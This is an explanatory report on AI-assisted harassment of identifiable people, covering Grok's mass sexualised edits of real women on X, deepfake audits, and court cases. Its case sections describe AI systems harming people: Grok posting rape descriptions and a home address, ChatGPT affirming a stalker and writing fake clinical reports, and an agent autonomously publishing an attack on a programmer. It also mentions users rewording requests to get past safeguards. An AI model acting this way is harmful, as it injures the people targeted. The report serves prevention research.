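# Preventing the use of AI systems to harass identifiable people

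## What is AI-assisted harassment of an identifiable person?

AI-assisted harassment of an identifiable person is the use of an AI system to produce or spread abusive, false or sexualised material about a real individual whom others can recognise. For example, the British broadcaster Narinder Kaur says that more than 20 pornographic deepfakes of her (realistic fake images and videos made with AI) have circulated on the social network X despite her repeated reports to the police, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026). A current model can make such pictures from a single ordinary photograph, such as an official portrait or a photograph from an event, as Shultz noted in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), an audit of sexual deepfakes of European members of parliament.

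AI-assisted harassment of an identifiable person includes abuse that a person orders, harm that follows from a system's mistake, and attacks that an AI program carries out with little or no human direction. The word "harassment" normally implies a harasser, and most cases have one, but some do not. For example, a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real man can cause him to lose a job even though nobody meant to harm him.

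### When a person is identifiable

A person can be identifiable without being named. The test used by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is whether one or more identifiers distinguish someone from the other members of a group. The ICO's *Can we identify an individual directly from the information we have?* includes the examples of an elderly man who lives at a certain house number and drives a Porsche, and the foster mother of a certain girl in a certain school year. According to the ICO's companion guidance, *Can we identify an individual indirectly from the information we have*, a combination of age, occupation and place of residence can be enough. Calling someone "the only dentist in" a small town identifies them as surely as giving their name, and more surely if the name is common.

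The regulator considers only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the technology available. It tells organisations to consider a determined searcher, such as a stalker or an estranged partner, as well as an average member of the public. On this view, whether a person is identifiable depends partly on how easy it is to search for them, and AI has made searching easier.

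A person who posts under a nickname can still be identifiable. Linking a pseudonymous account to its owner used to take an investigator hours, which protected most people in practice. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, removed names and direct identifiers, and had an AI agent search the web for the person behind each summary. The agent found 226 of them, named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each wrong answer would have attributed one person's words to somebody else. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. All 338 users had linked their accounts to a public LinkedIn profile, so they were easier to find than people who try to stay hidden.

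Faces work in a similar way. Acquaintances recognise them, and software can match them. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) gives the example of Clearview AI, whose facial recognition model links photographs of unknown people to their presence online. For sexual images, the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) uses a narrower definition than the ICO's. The person must appear at least partly in the image, along with a face, likeness or other distinguishing feature such as a unique birthmark. If someone puts one woman's face on another woman's body, it is unclear under that wording whether the Act protects the second woman, a problem the law firm C.A. Goldberg raised in *Everything you need to know about the Take It Down Act*.

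### Targeting and general toxicity

Targeting means aiming abusive, false or sexualised material at one identifiable person. Much of the research on online abuse concerns the broader category usually called toxicity, which covers slurs, insults and other hostility, whoever it is aimed at. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) distinguishes abuse directed at a specific individual or entity from abuse generalised to a group, and explicit abuse from implicit abuse.

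Those two properties vary independently, so rude wording is a poor guide to whether a text targets someone. A rant full of slurs may be about nobody in particular. A calm, false statement that a named teacher lost her last job for touching a pupil contains no offensive words but could end her career.

Later classifications keep the distinction but define its boundaries differently. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful output from language models, has a separate category for harassment, which it defines as directed attacks that aim to intimidate or silence. It recognizes that a text can be both harassing and toxic, and it counts attacks on groups as harassment, which the narrower sense of targeting leaves out. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, exclude abuse of concepts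 such as a belief system or a country because they consider harsh criticism of ideas part of public debate.

They also describe an earlier scheme that separates abuse of someone taking part in the conversation from abuse of someone who is absent but clearly identified. This distinction matters for chatbots because when a user asks for an attack on a former partner, the partner is absent. The partner might see a post on a social network and answer or report it, but has no way to know that text in a private chat exists.

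### Three kinds of output and three causes

The first kind of output is abusive or threatening messages. These are mostly text, though images can also be threatening. Hsu (2025), in *Generative AI-powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising*, reported that AI is making death threats much more realistic. False statements of fact need not be rude to do harm. They harm someone when readers believe them, and in some circumstances the law treats them as defamation. Sexualised images include those made by nudification, which uses AI to turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual one. These images humiliate the person in them even when every viewer knows they are fake, which is the point of the title of UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026).

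Any of these can arise because a user asks for it. The best-known wave of such requests, which Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* dates to January 2026, involved xAI's chatbot Grok. The system can also produce them by mistake. Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which is called hallucination, and the advocacy group Transparency Coalition counts this among the privacy harms of AI. The remaining cause is an AI agent, a language model that can search, post and send messages by itself. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh judged that probably no human had told the agent to attack him.

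| | A user asks | The system errs | An agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abusive or threatening messages** | Someone used AI to make realistic threats against an internet activist, as Hsu reported | | An agent published a personal attack on Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code |
| **False statements of fact** | | An AI system told a living man that he was dead, in an example from Transparency Coalition | The same post presented invented details about Shambaugh as true |
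| **Sexualised images** | Grok users turned ordinary posted photos into sexualised images of real people, in Privacy International's account | | |

Current systems can also produce the kinds of harassment that the blank cells represent. A user can have a text model write an invented life history and pass it off as real, and an image generator can add nudity that nobody requested. An agent with access to an image tool could make a sexualised picture and post it.

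Where prevention has to start depends on the cause. When a user requests harassing material, the company can refuse before any of it exists. Refusing bad requests doesn't prevent hallucinations, which often follow an innocent question from someone who doesn't know the answer is wrong. An agent may be acting on a vague instruction its owner gave days earlier, and its text can reach the public before any human has read it.

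### Who can see and control what

A typical case involves five parties. The developer trains the model, the deploying company builds it into a product, and the user makes the request or sets the agent running. The platform is where the output spreads, and the target is the person the output is about.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, test results, and use of the model through its own service | How the model behaves by default, who may use it, and whether others can download it |
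| Deploying company | Requests and outputs in its own product | Instructions to the model, filters, user accounts |
| Platform | The published item, the account behind it, its spread, and complaints; usually not the request that produced it | Removal, visibility, suspension of accounts |
| User | The request, the purpose and the relationship to the target | What to ask for and what to publish |
| Target | Only what has surfaced, often late | Reports, complaints and legal claims |

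The table does not show that often only the target can say with confidence whether they agreed to an image or did what a text alleges. Yet the target is usually the last to become involved. The user may also know the truth, but a user who means harm has no reason to tell it.

One company can hold several of these roles. xAI develops Grok, which also runs inside X, so a user could request a picture and share it with an audience without leaving the group's services. UNICEF warned that risks can compound when companies embed generative tools in social media platforms, because manipulated images spread rapidly there. This arrangement also lets a company see more of what happens than usual, from the request for an image to the complaint about it.

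At the other extreme, nobody fills some of the roles. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. SecurityBrief UK, reporting on a study by the organisation Humane Intelligence, noted that people can use such models with few or no safeguards. The developer of a downloaded model does not see the requests, and a user who runs it at home has no deploying company to answer to. Shambaugh found a similar gap with agents, because the software running the agent that attacked him was on personal computers and no central company could switch it off.

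### The layers of protection

Companies can stop a harmful output at several points, starting with the model's training. The developer shows the model examples of good and bad answers until it tends to decline certain requests, such as one for a nude picture of a named actress, though unusual wording can sometimes get around this training. The deploying company can then add instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A homework helper, for instance, might be instructed never to discuss private individuals.

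A classifier is a model, separate from the main one and usually smaller, that sorts requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and not allowed so that the product can block the ones that aren't allowed. Checking outputs as well as requests helps when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful picture. Classifiers can also flag legitimate content by mistake, which is called a false positive. For example, if a woman pastes in threats she has received to get help with a police report, a classifier may flag her message as if she were writing the threats herself. When the main model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, researchers call it over-refusal.

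Account monitoring means reviewing many requests from the same account together. One question about where a woman works is unremarkable, but thirty questions about her in a week, covering her gym, her car and her children's school, suggest harassment. A company can notice this pattern only if it keeps records of requests and links them to an account.

Removal after publication is the last layer, and the only one the target can start. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform that receives a valid request must remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. By then, people may have seen and saved the image. Search engines add further delay. Shultz found that 47 records from one deepfake site still appeared in Google results more than a month after its domain was seized.

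A user who downloads a model can avoid most of these layers. The downloaded model keeps its training, but a user with some skill can retrain it to stop refusing. The user also decides whether to keep any instructions or classifiers, and no company monitors their use. The only remaining layer is removal of the content, which applies only if the user publishes it.

### Private individuals and public figures

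A system that refused to write anything unflattering about real people would be of little use for journalism, history and politics. Both ethics and law distinguish private individuals, who have no public role, from public figures, whose office, fame or part in a public dispute opens them to wider comment. People need to be able to criticise and mock those who hold power over them. Public figures can also usually answer back and be heard, while a false rumour about a private individual may be the only thing that comes up when someone searches for their name. US defamation law reflects this difference by requiring public figures to prove more than private individuals.

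The boundary is blurry. A volunteer who maintains a popular piece of software has some public role, though hardly a senator's.

The argument for allowing harsh comment on what public figures do does not extend to sexual images of them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not distinguish between people by fame. For a fake image of an adult, it considers whether what is depicted is a matter of public concern and whether the person voluntarily exposed it in a public or commercial setting. A fake nude made from a minister's official portrait meets neither condition.

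Holding public office increases exposure to this kind of abuse, especially for women. Shultz found 138 women and nine men depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it among 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union, including one in fourteen of the women. Ordinary people's moral judgements may also depend on who the target is. Henry, Beard and Given (2026) examined this in *'It's still abuse'* by presenting short fictional cases to 7,231 respondents in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

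### What AI changes

People forged photographs and sent anonymous threats long before language models existed. AI has mainly made such harassment faster and cheaper. In an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, an agent used clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but it worked in minutes and for a few dollars. Harassment also takes less skill now. Shultz found pages that collect politicians' biographies and ordinary photos and link straight to nudification apps, so a visitor can produce a fake in a few clicks. GenderIT cites a May 2025 study by the Oxford Internet Institute that counted about 35,000 publicly downloadable deepfake generators, 96% of them targeting identifiable women.

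Recent surveys indicate how common AI-generated sexual image abuse is. In a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States led by RMIT University, 7% had experienced some form of AI-generated image abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). UNICEF estimates that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, extrapolating from household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In a national survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in Australia, more than one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse involved AI, as ICMEC Australia reported in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*.

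In the RMIT survey, men reported the abuse more than twice as often as women (10.2% against 3.8%), which seems at odds with the counts of published deepfakes. Women described worse effects, including fear for their safety. The survey counted threats to release an image as well as making or sharing one, so sexual blackmail of men may account for part of the difference. Self-reports also miss people who don't know that a fake of them exists.

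## How are image generators used to sexualise real people?

An AI image editor takes a photograph and a written instruction and produces a new picture. It keeps the parts it isn't asked to change, such as the face and the room, and fills in the rest with whatever its training makes likely. When someone asks it to undress a woman in a photo, it makes up a body to go with her face, so the result shows nothing true about her real body. The same function can change the colour of a jacket or remove a passer-by from a holiday picture, so any good general-purpose editor can nudify photos unless its developer prevents it.

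Websites and apps built for the purpose have long let people make sexualised images of real people. In the winter of 2025–26, xAI's Grok also let them do this inside a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

### How Grok's image editor reached X

By August 2025 xAI was offering an image and video generator called Grok Imagine. Its "Spicy" mode turned AI-generated pictures into sexualised video clips, according to a lawsuit by the state of Oregon summarised in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). The tool was then part of a standalone app, which made it somewhat harder to use a real person's photo, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). Fifteen groups led by the federation still called for an investigation in August 2025.

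In December the company made image generation and editing available to all users, according to a parallel lawsuit by Virginia that OPB reported in *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Newswav dates the feature for altering real photos on X to 29 December.

When a woman posted a photo of herself, a stranger could reply, tag the @grok account and ask it to remove her clothes. Grok's account then generated the altered picture and posted it publicly. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) describes this combination of an image editor and an audience on the same platform as the starting point of both states' cases.

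### How the abuse spread

Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

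The Guardian reported that a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Users coached one another on wording and suggested variations. Some made their requests directly under women's self-portraits. The requests and results were public, so anyone who saw one could copy it.

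Conger and colleagues found that the women whose photos users altered included influencers, musicians and actresses, as well as others who appeared to be ordinary users of X. On 5 January, one woman replied "Immediately delete this" to a sexualised picture of herself. By 7 January, users were also altering photos to show women in bikinis with swastikas on them, according to Futurism.

Sexual deepfakes had never appeared in public in such numbers. Conger and colleagues compared the episode with one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. The totals are not equivalent, because a video takes more work than an edited picture. But the forum had taken years to build its collection, and people had to seek out the site to see it.

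### What the company changed

X first responded by limiting image creation through Grok to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues or 9 January according to Futurism. The number of images fell sharply. But as Popular AI notes, a paywall changes who can request an edit, not which edits the tool will make. Subscribers could still generate images undressing people, and the restriction "simply made that generation profitable", according to Virginia's lawsuit. Grok's website remained free and, according to Futurism, still produced graphic sexual images of real people.

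On 14 January, X's safety account said the company had introduced technical measures to stop the @grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied to paying users too. X also blocked the feature by location in places where such images are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

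The January limits led Grok to largely ignore requests for bikinis on X, though it still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits, Conger and colleagues found. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, a coalition of US attorneys general wrote that the company's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* images, from the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia, lists one of the coalition's further demands, a setting that would let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content. This would give the person in the photo a say before an altered picture exists.

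The largest gap in the new limits was that they covered Grok's account on X but not its app or website. Conger and colleagues reported that users there could still generate sexual content in private. Pictures made in private do not humiliate anyone until someone shares them, but they are much harder for outsiders to count.

### What later tests found

Journalists and investigators kept testing Grok for the rest of the year. In early February Reuters could still get it to produce deepfake nudes, according to Social Media Today. Engadget reported on a separate test in *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. In that test, the safeguards stopped some of the more obvious requests, but creative wording still got around them. After an NBC report in April, X's safety team said it prohibited users from generating non-consensual explicit deepfakes and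 from using its tools to undress real people.

In June *Wired* reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the consent of the person shown, Social Media Today reported. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the people shown included celebrities and an American congresswoman, and that guides to getting around Grok's restrictions were circulating openly. xAI and X did not answer *Wired*'s questions, but the material disappeared from the site soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

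*Wired*'s finding is stronger evidence about hosting than about generation, because an image that was online in June could have been made months earlier. The finding does show that the company had left such images at public addresses on its own website, where it could find and delete them without anyone else's help.

In the most recent test, Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued on 23 November, according to Popular AI. None of these tests measures how often Grok complies with abusive requests, because testers look for failures and report the ones they find. But an inconsistent safeguard offers the person in the photograph limited protection if a user can reword the request and try again.

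The company blames its users. In a statement quoted by Silverman, it said that the people who made this material had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said that it had promptly tightened its protections and now screens every request and output. Virginia alleges that users openly traded ways around Grok's limits and that the company was slow to close them. The company's explanation may fit the later months, when users needed workarounds, but it is hard to reconcile with the first week of January, when Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of images a day and many users simply asked for them.

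### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. Using AI to help sort them, the CCDH classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, according to figures reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of those, 101 appeared to show children. Assuming the same proportions across all 4.6 million images, the CCDH estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

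If the sample was truly random, it is large enough to make the 3 million figure accurate to within about 1%, leaving aside errors in classification. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, each of which represents about 230 in the total. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging the age of a person in an altered picture adds further error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that there were "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The estimate does not justify "at least", because the true number could be lower and some pictures that the CCDH counted might fall outside a legal definition of abuse material.

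The CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news. If a man asked for a picture of himself in a bikini as a joke, it would count. So would a picture of an invented person, since Grok can also generate images from text alone. The 3 million figure is therefore not the number of non-consensual images. Nor is it the number of victims, because one woman could appear in dozens of pictures. But it also leaves out everything that users made privately in the app or on the website.

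Other researchers measured the same images in different ways. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, looked at clothing. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed one day of Grok's posts for Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), and TechSpot reported her estimate of the overall share.

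| Estimate | Images covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, in The Decoder | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53%, of whom 81% appeared to be women |
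| Oh, in Bloomberg and TechSpot | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour; 85% of Grok's images |

The estimates differ less when they count the same kind of image. The CCDH's total includes almost two million images of women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, which is close to the 1.8 million that Conger and colleagues described as conservative. The hourly rates differ more. The CCDH's average of 190 sexualised images a minute, or 11,400 an hour, is well above Oh's figure, perhaps because she measured a quieter day or collected fewer of the posts. Together, the estimates make it very likely that Grok posted well over a million sexualised images of women in less than two weeks, but they do not establish how many real women the images showed.

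According to Oregon's Department of Justice, nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the CCDH identified were still publicly accessible in posts on X a week or more later. The Record reported in *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) that some of the images remained available at separate web addresses even after X had removed the posts.

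### The dedicated nudification trade

Grok's restrictions did not affect the services that exist only to make such images. Nudification apps take in millions of euros a year, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament. Most nudification sites are small, and many operate from outside the European Union under anonymous owners.

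Users reach nudification apps by several routes. An ordinary web search for a particular woman's name can bring up a page that pairs her biography and photos with a link to one of these apps. Shultz and colleagues call such pages gateway sites. The pages may contain no sexual images. People also post requests in forums for images of a named person.

Social networks are another route. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, who leads technical research at AlgorithmWatch, quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour or "a girl you know without clothes". The post reads like an advertisement aimed at people who already have someone in mind. Marsh argues that the problem on X goes much further than Grok and says that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's attempts to study it.

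The trade also depends on ordinary businesses. App stores distribute some of the apps, payment companies process the fees, and hosting companies and domain registrars keep the sites online. Shultz and colleagues want all of them to have legal duties, because an operator who loses one website can open another but would find it harder to operate without a way to take payments.

Open-weight models make the trade cheap to enter, because an app's operator can download an image generator instead of developing one, and put a simple website in front of it. The downloadable deepfake generators that the Oxford Internet Institute counted are part of this trade. Many such generators are small add-on files that adjust an existing model to reproduce one particular person's appearance. When a court or a company closes a website, people still have the copies of the model they downloaded.

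Google also kept listing the seized deepfake site from Shultz's earlier audit. When Shultz and colleagues searched for European politicians nearly four months after the seizure in June 2026, Google still returned results from the site for ten of them.

### The audit of the European Parliament

Those searches were part of an audit that Shultz and colleagues carried out between 26 and 30 September and published in October. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or intrusive candid photos of women. They set up ten custom Google search engines, each covering 20 sites, and collected the results automatically without downloading any images.

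The audit found 50 members of the Parliament who were depicted on these sites or otherwise associated with them, 46 of them women. About one in six women in the Parliament were affected, compared with fewer than one in a hundred men. The 50 members came from all the major political groups.

However, "affected" covers a wide range of situations, and only the audit's first category means that the researchers found a manipulated image online.

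| Category | What the search found | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Live image | A site was hosting manipulated sexual imagery of the member | 8 |
| Gateway page | A page about the member linked to AI tools for making such images | 22 |
| Active result | A named page, source material or a forum request was still online | 11 |
| Leftover result | Google listed a page, but its content was gone or may never have existed | 37 |
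| Removed domain | Google still listed a page from a site that authorities had taken down | 26 |

The numbers add up to 104 because a member can fall into several categories. All eight members with live images were women. The first three rows add up to 41, so at least nine of the 50 members had only leftover results or results from removed domains. Some of the leftover results may come from sites that used a politician's name to attract search traffic and never had any pictures of her.

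The other 42 members may also have been harmed. A gateway page means someone has prepared the material for an attack on a named woman, and visitors may have used it and kept the results. A search result that pairs her name with pornography can damage her even if the link is dead. The method misses images that don't carry the person's name, pages Google has not indexed, and anything people share in private groups. So at least eight members have such images online, and the count of 50 measures exposure to the trade.

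Shultz's earlier audit found traces of one in fourteen women in the EU's national parliaments. The higher share in the European Parliament fits the researchers' view that exposure grows with a woman's visibility. But they also searched more sites the second time, which alone would raise the share, so the two audits do not show how much of the difference comes from visibility.

### Harm to the people depicted

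Women in the RMIT survey described fear for their safety, but online abuse can also discourage women from staying in politics. The German organisation HateAid, cited by Shultz and colleagues, found that 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work completely. The figure covers threats and insults as well as deepfakes, so it does not isolate the effect of sexual images. It does suggest that a further source of abuse could push out women who are already close to giving up.

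Pupils may be targeted by their own classmates. A Pennsylvania mother told Silverman that a male classmate had allegedly used an AI app to create sexualised videos of her teenage daughter and four other girls. The daughter learned about the videos when friends approached her at school, after other pupils already knew. Prosecutors charged the boy with harassment, and he was offered a diversion programme, according to the mother, who said the family had been completely unprepared.

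The UNICEF and Australian surveys indicate that AI-made sexual images of young people are far from rare. But their figures cover the young people depicted and do not show how many of the images came from other pupils.

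## How have chatbots and AI agents been used against particular people?

Chatbots help harassers in different ways than image generators do. They can talk to strangers in a woman's name, write many pages about her, tell a stalker that he is right, or look up where she lives. In most documented cases, a person used the chatbot as a tool. The main exception is the agent that attacked Shambaugh, the volunteer programmer, in February 2026.

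### A chatbot posing as its target

James Florence, an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed more than a dozen women over 16 years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he gave at least three chatbots one woman's name, picture and other identifying details. The chatbots had sexually explicit conversations with strangers on several platforms and told them how to contact or find her. Koebler, a journalist who covered the arrest, reported that one chatbot imitated a professor on a website for AI sex bots and gave out her name and address.

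Florence did much of this without AI. For example, he created a false profile of another woman, with invented stories and her home address, and invited strangers to contact her for sex. But someone has to answer the replies to such a profile, and a chatbot can do that at any hour and with many men at once. A man who believes he has been chatting with the woman herself also has more reason to think she wants him to visit.

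Prosecutors released a picture of one chatbot's programming, which contained the victim's contact information. The chatbot's host could have found that information before anyone used the chatbot. Florence pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography, and a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison that July. Many of the women were still getting threatening messages from strangers who had found the material.

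### Encouragement for a stalker

Brett Dadig, a would-be influencer from the Pittsburgh area, stalked 11 women in 2025, most of whom he had met at gyms. He turned up uninvited at their homes, followed them from work and talked on his podcast about breaking women's jaws and fingers. He also used ChatGPT, which he called his "therapist" and "best friend", according to the indictment described in Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*. By his account, ChatGPT told him that the "haters" his podcast attracted were good for him, that he might meet his wife at a gym, and that he should keep messaging women.

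None of the ChatGPT replies that Court Watch quotes contains a threat or names a victim. Most people could keep posting and go to the gym, as ChatGPT advised, without harming anyone. The advice was dangerous for Dadig because several gyms had already banned him for harassing women, and ChatGPT could take that into account only if he mentioned it.

Those bans also make it hard to tell how much difference the chatbot made. They date from the summer of 2024, well before the crimes in the federal case began in May 2025. The indictment relies largely on Dadig's own descriptions of ChatGPT's replies, and he had reason to present them as approval. His lawyer said that he was severely mentally ill at the time, TribLive reported. Dadig could have found a gym or recorded a podcast without a chatbot. If ChatGPT made a difference, it did so by agreeing with him when other people were telling him to stop.

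He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison and called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

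### Fake psychological reports about a former partner

A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend and wrote the material he used against her. According to her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), he used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to assess her after she ended the relationship. It produced dozens of reports styled as clinical evaluations. One gave him 96% for integrity and her 26%, and several mentioned a psychological citation style that does not exist. He sent her family, friends, managers and business associates an analysis that scored her 31.2 out of 120.

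Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported Doe's claim that her former partner could not have produced so many long, authoritative-looking documents so quickly without GPT-4o. The look of authority may matter more than the speed, because a manager who receives a table of scores may take it for an expert's opinion, whereas a page of insults mostly reflects on its writer. He made most of his threats by voicemail and text message, which needed no AI. Doe says that he also used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that she might be dead, and sent it to her family.

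On Doe's account, OpenAI had several chances to notice:

- On 28 August 2025 it closed the man's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal the same day.
- On 29 August it restored the account and apologised to him.
- Within days he emailed its safety team a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name.
- On 13 November Doe wrote to the company herself, identified him by name and email address, and described the reports. A reply called her message "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more.

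In January 2026 police arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

Doe has no access to the man's chats. Her lawyers reconstructed events from the reports he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, and emails to OpenAI on which he copied her. These are good evidence of what ChatGPT produced and what OpenAI knew, but they do not show what he typed or whether ChatGPT ever refused. In the complaint, her lawyers also treat a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violence. The law professor Volokh (2026), in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, thinks the title more likely refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives the fetus of oxygen.

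Doe is suing for negligence and defective design, whereas other people falsely accused by chatbots have sued for defamation. On 13 April 2026, a California judge told OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A criminal court had ordered his release days earlier. Volokh sees no free-speech problem if OpenAI chooses to ban a user, but he does see one in a court order, because the man was not a party to the case and the judge did not hear from him. OpenAI argued that a total ban would be too broad, since the man might also use ChatGPT to look things up. A narrower order, covering only material about Doe, would work only if OpenAI could recognise her in his requests.

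In one case, OpenAI acted on its own initiative after a user stated a threat outright. Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. The company reported him to the FBI, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026). He accepted a plea deal in August and received eight years' probation, the first two with electronic monitoring.

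The requests from Doe's former boyfriend were harder to recognise as harmful, because anyone might ask for an analysis of a breakup. But Doe's letter in November supplied the context that his requests may have lacked. If her account is right, OpenAI's main failure was how it handled her complaint.

### Violent posts about a named critic

Grok posted violent text about a real person in its public replies on X months before it posted sexualised images there. On 8 July 2025, users got the chatbot to post detailed descriptions of raping Will Stancil, a Minnesota political commentator, and it helped one of them plan a break-in at his home. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), a law journal post, describes both incidents. The Independent reported that Stancil had earlier drawn attention to another violent post by Grok. By the end of 8 July, he had counted hundreds of posts about himself,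 according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok*.

Stancil said that Grok used to refuse such requests, but this time "it just started spitting them out". Grok also posted praise of Hitler that day, so the failure was not specific to Stancil. According to the AI Incident Database, Musk had announced before the episode that Grok had improved.

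Any of these users could have written a violent fantasy and posted it from their own account, but they would have risked a suspension or a police report. Instead, Grok wrote the text and published it under its own name, and a user could get another one by typing a sentence. Stancil found the people asking more unnerving than the answers, and someone who asks how to get into a stranger's house may intend to do it.

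X eventually deleted some of the posts and took Grok offline, though many were still up the next morning. Stancil said he was willing to sue.

### Home addresses

Doxxing is publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, without their consent. Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*, reported that Grok did this on X to Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports. Portnoy had posted a photo of his front lawn, which vandals had damaged, and Grok publicly gave what appeared to be his exact address.

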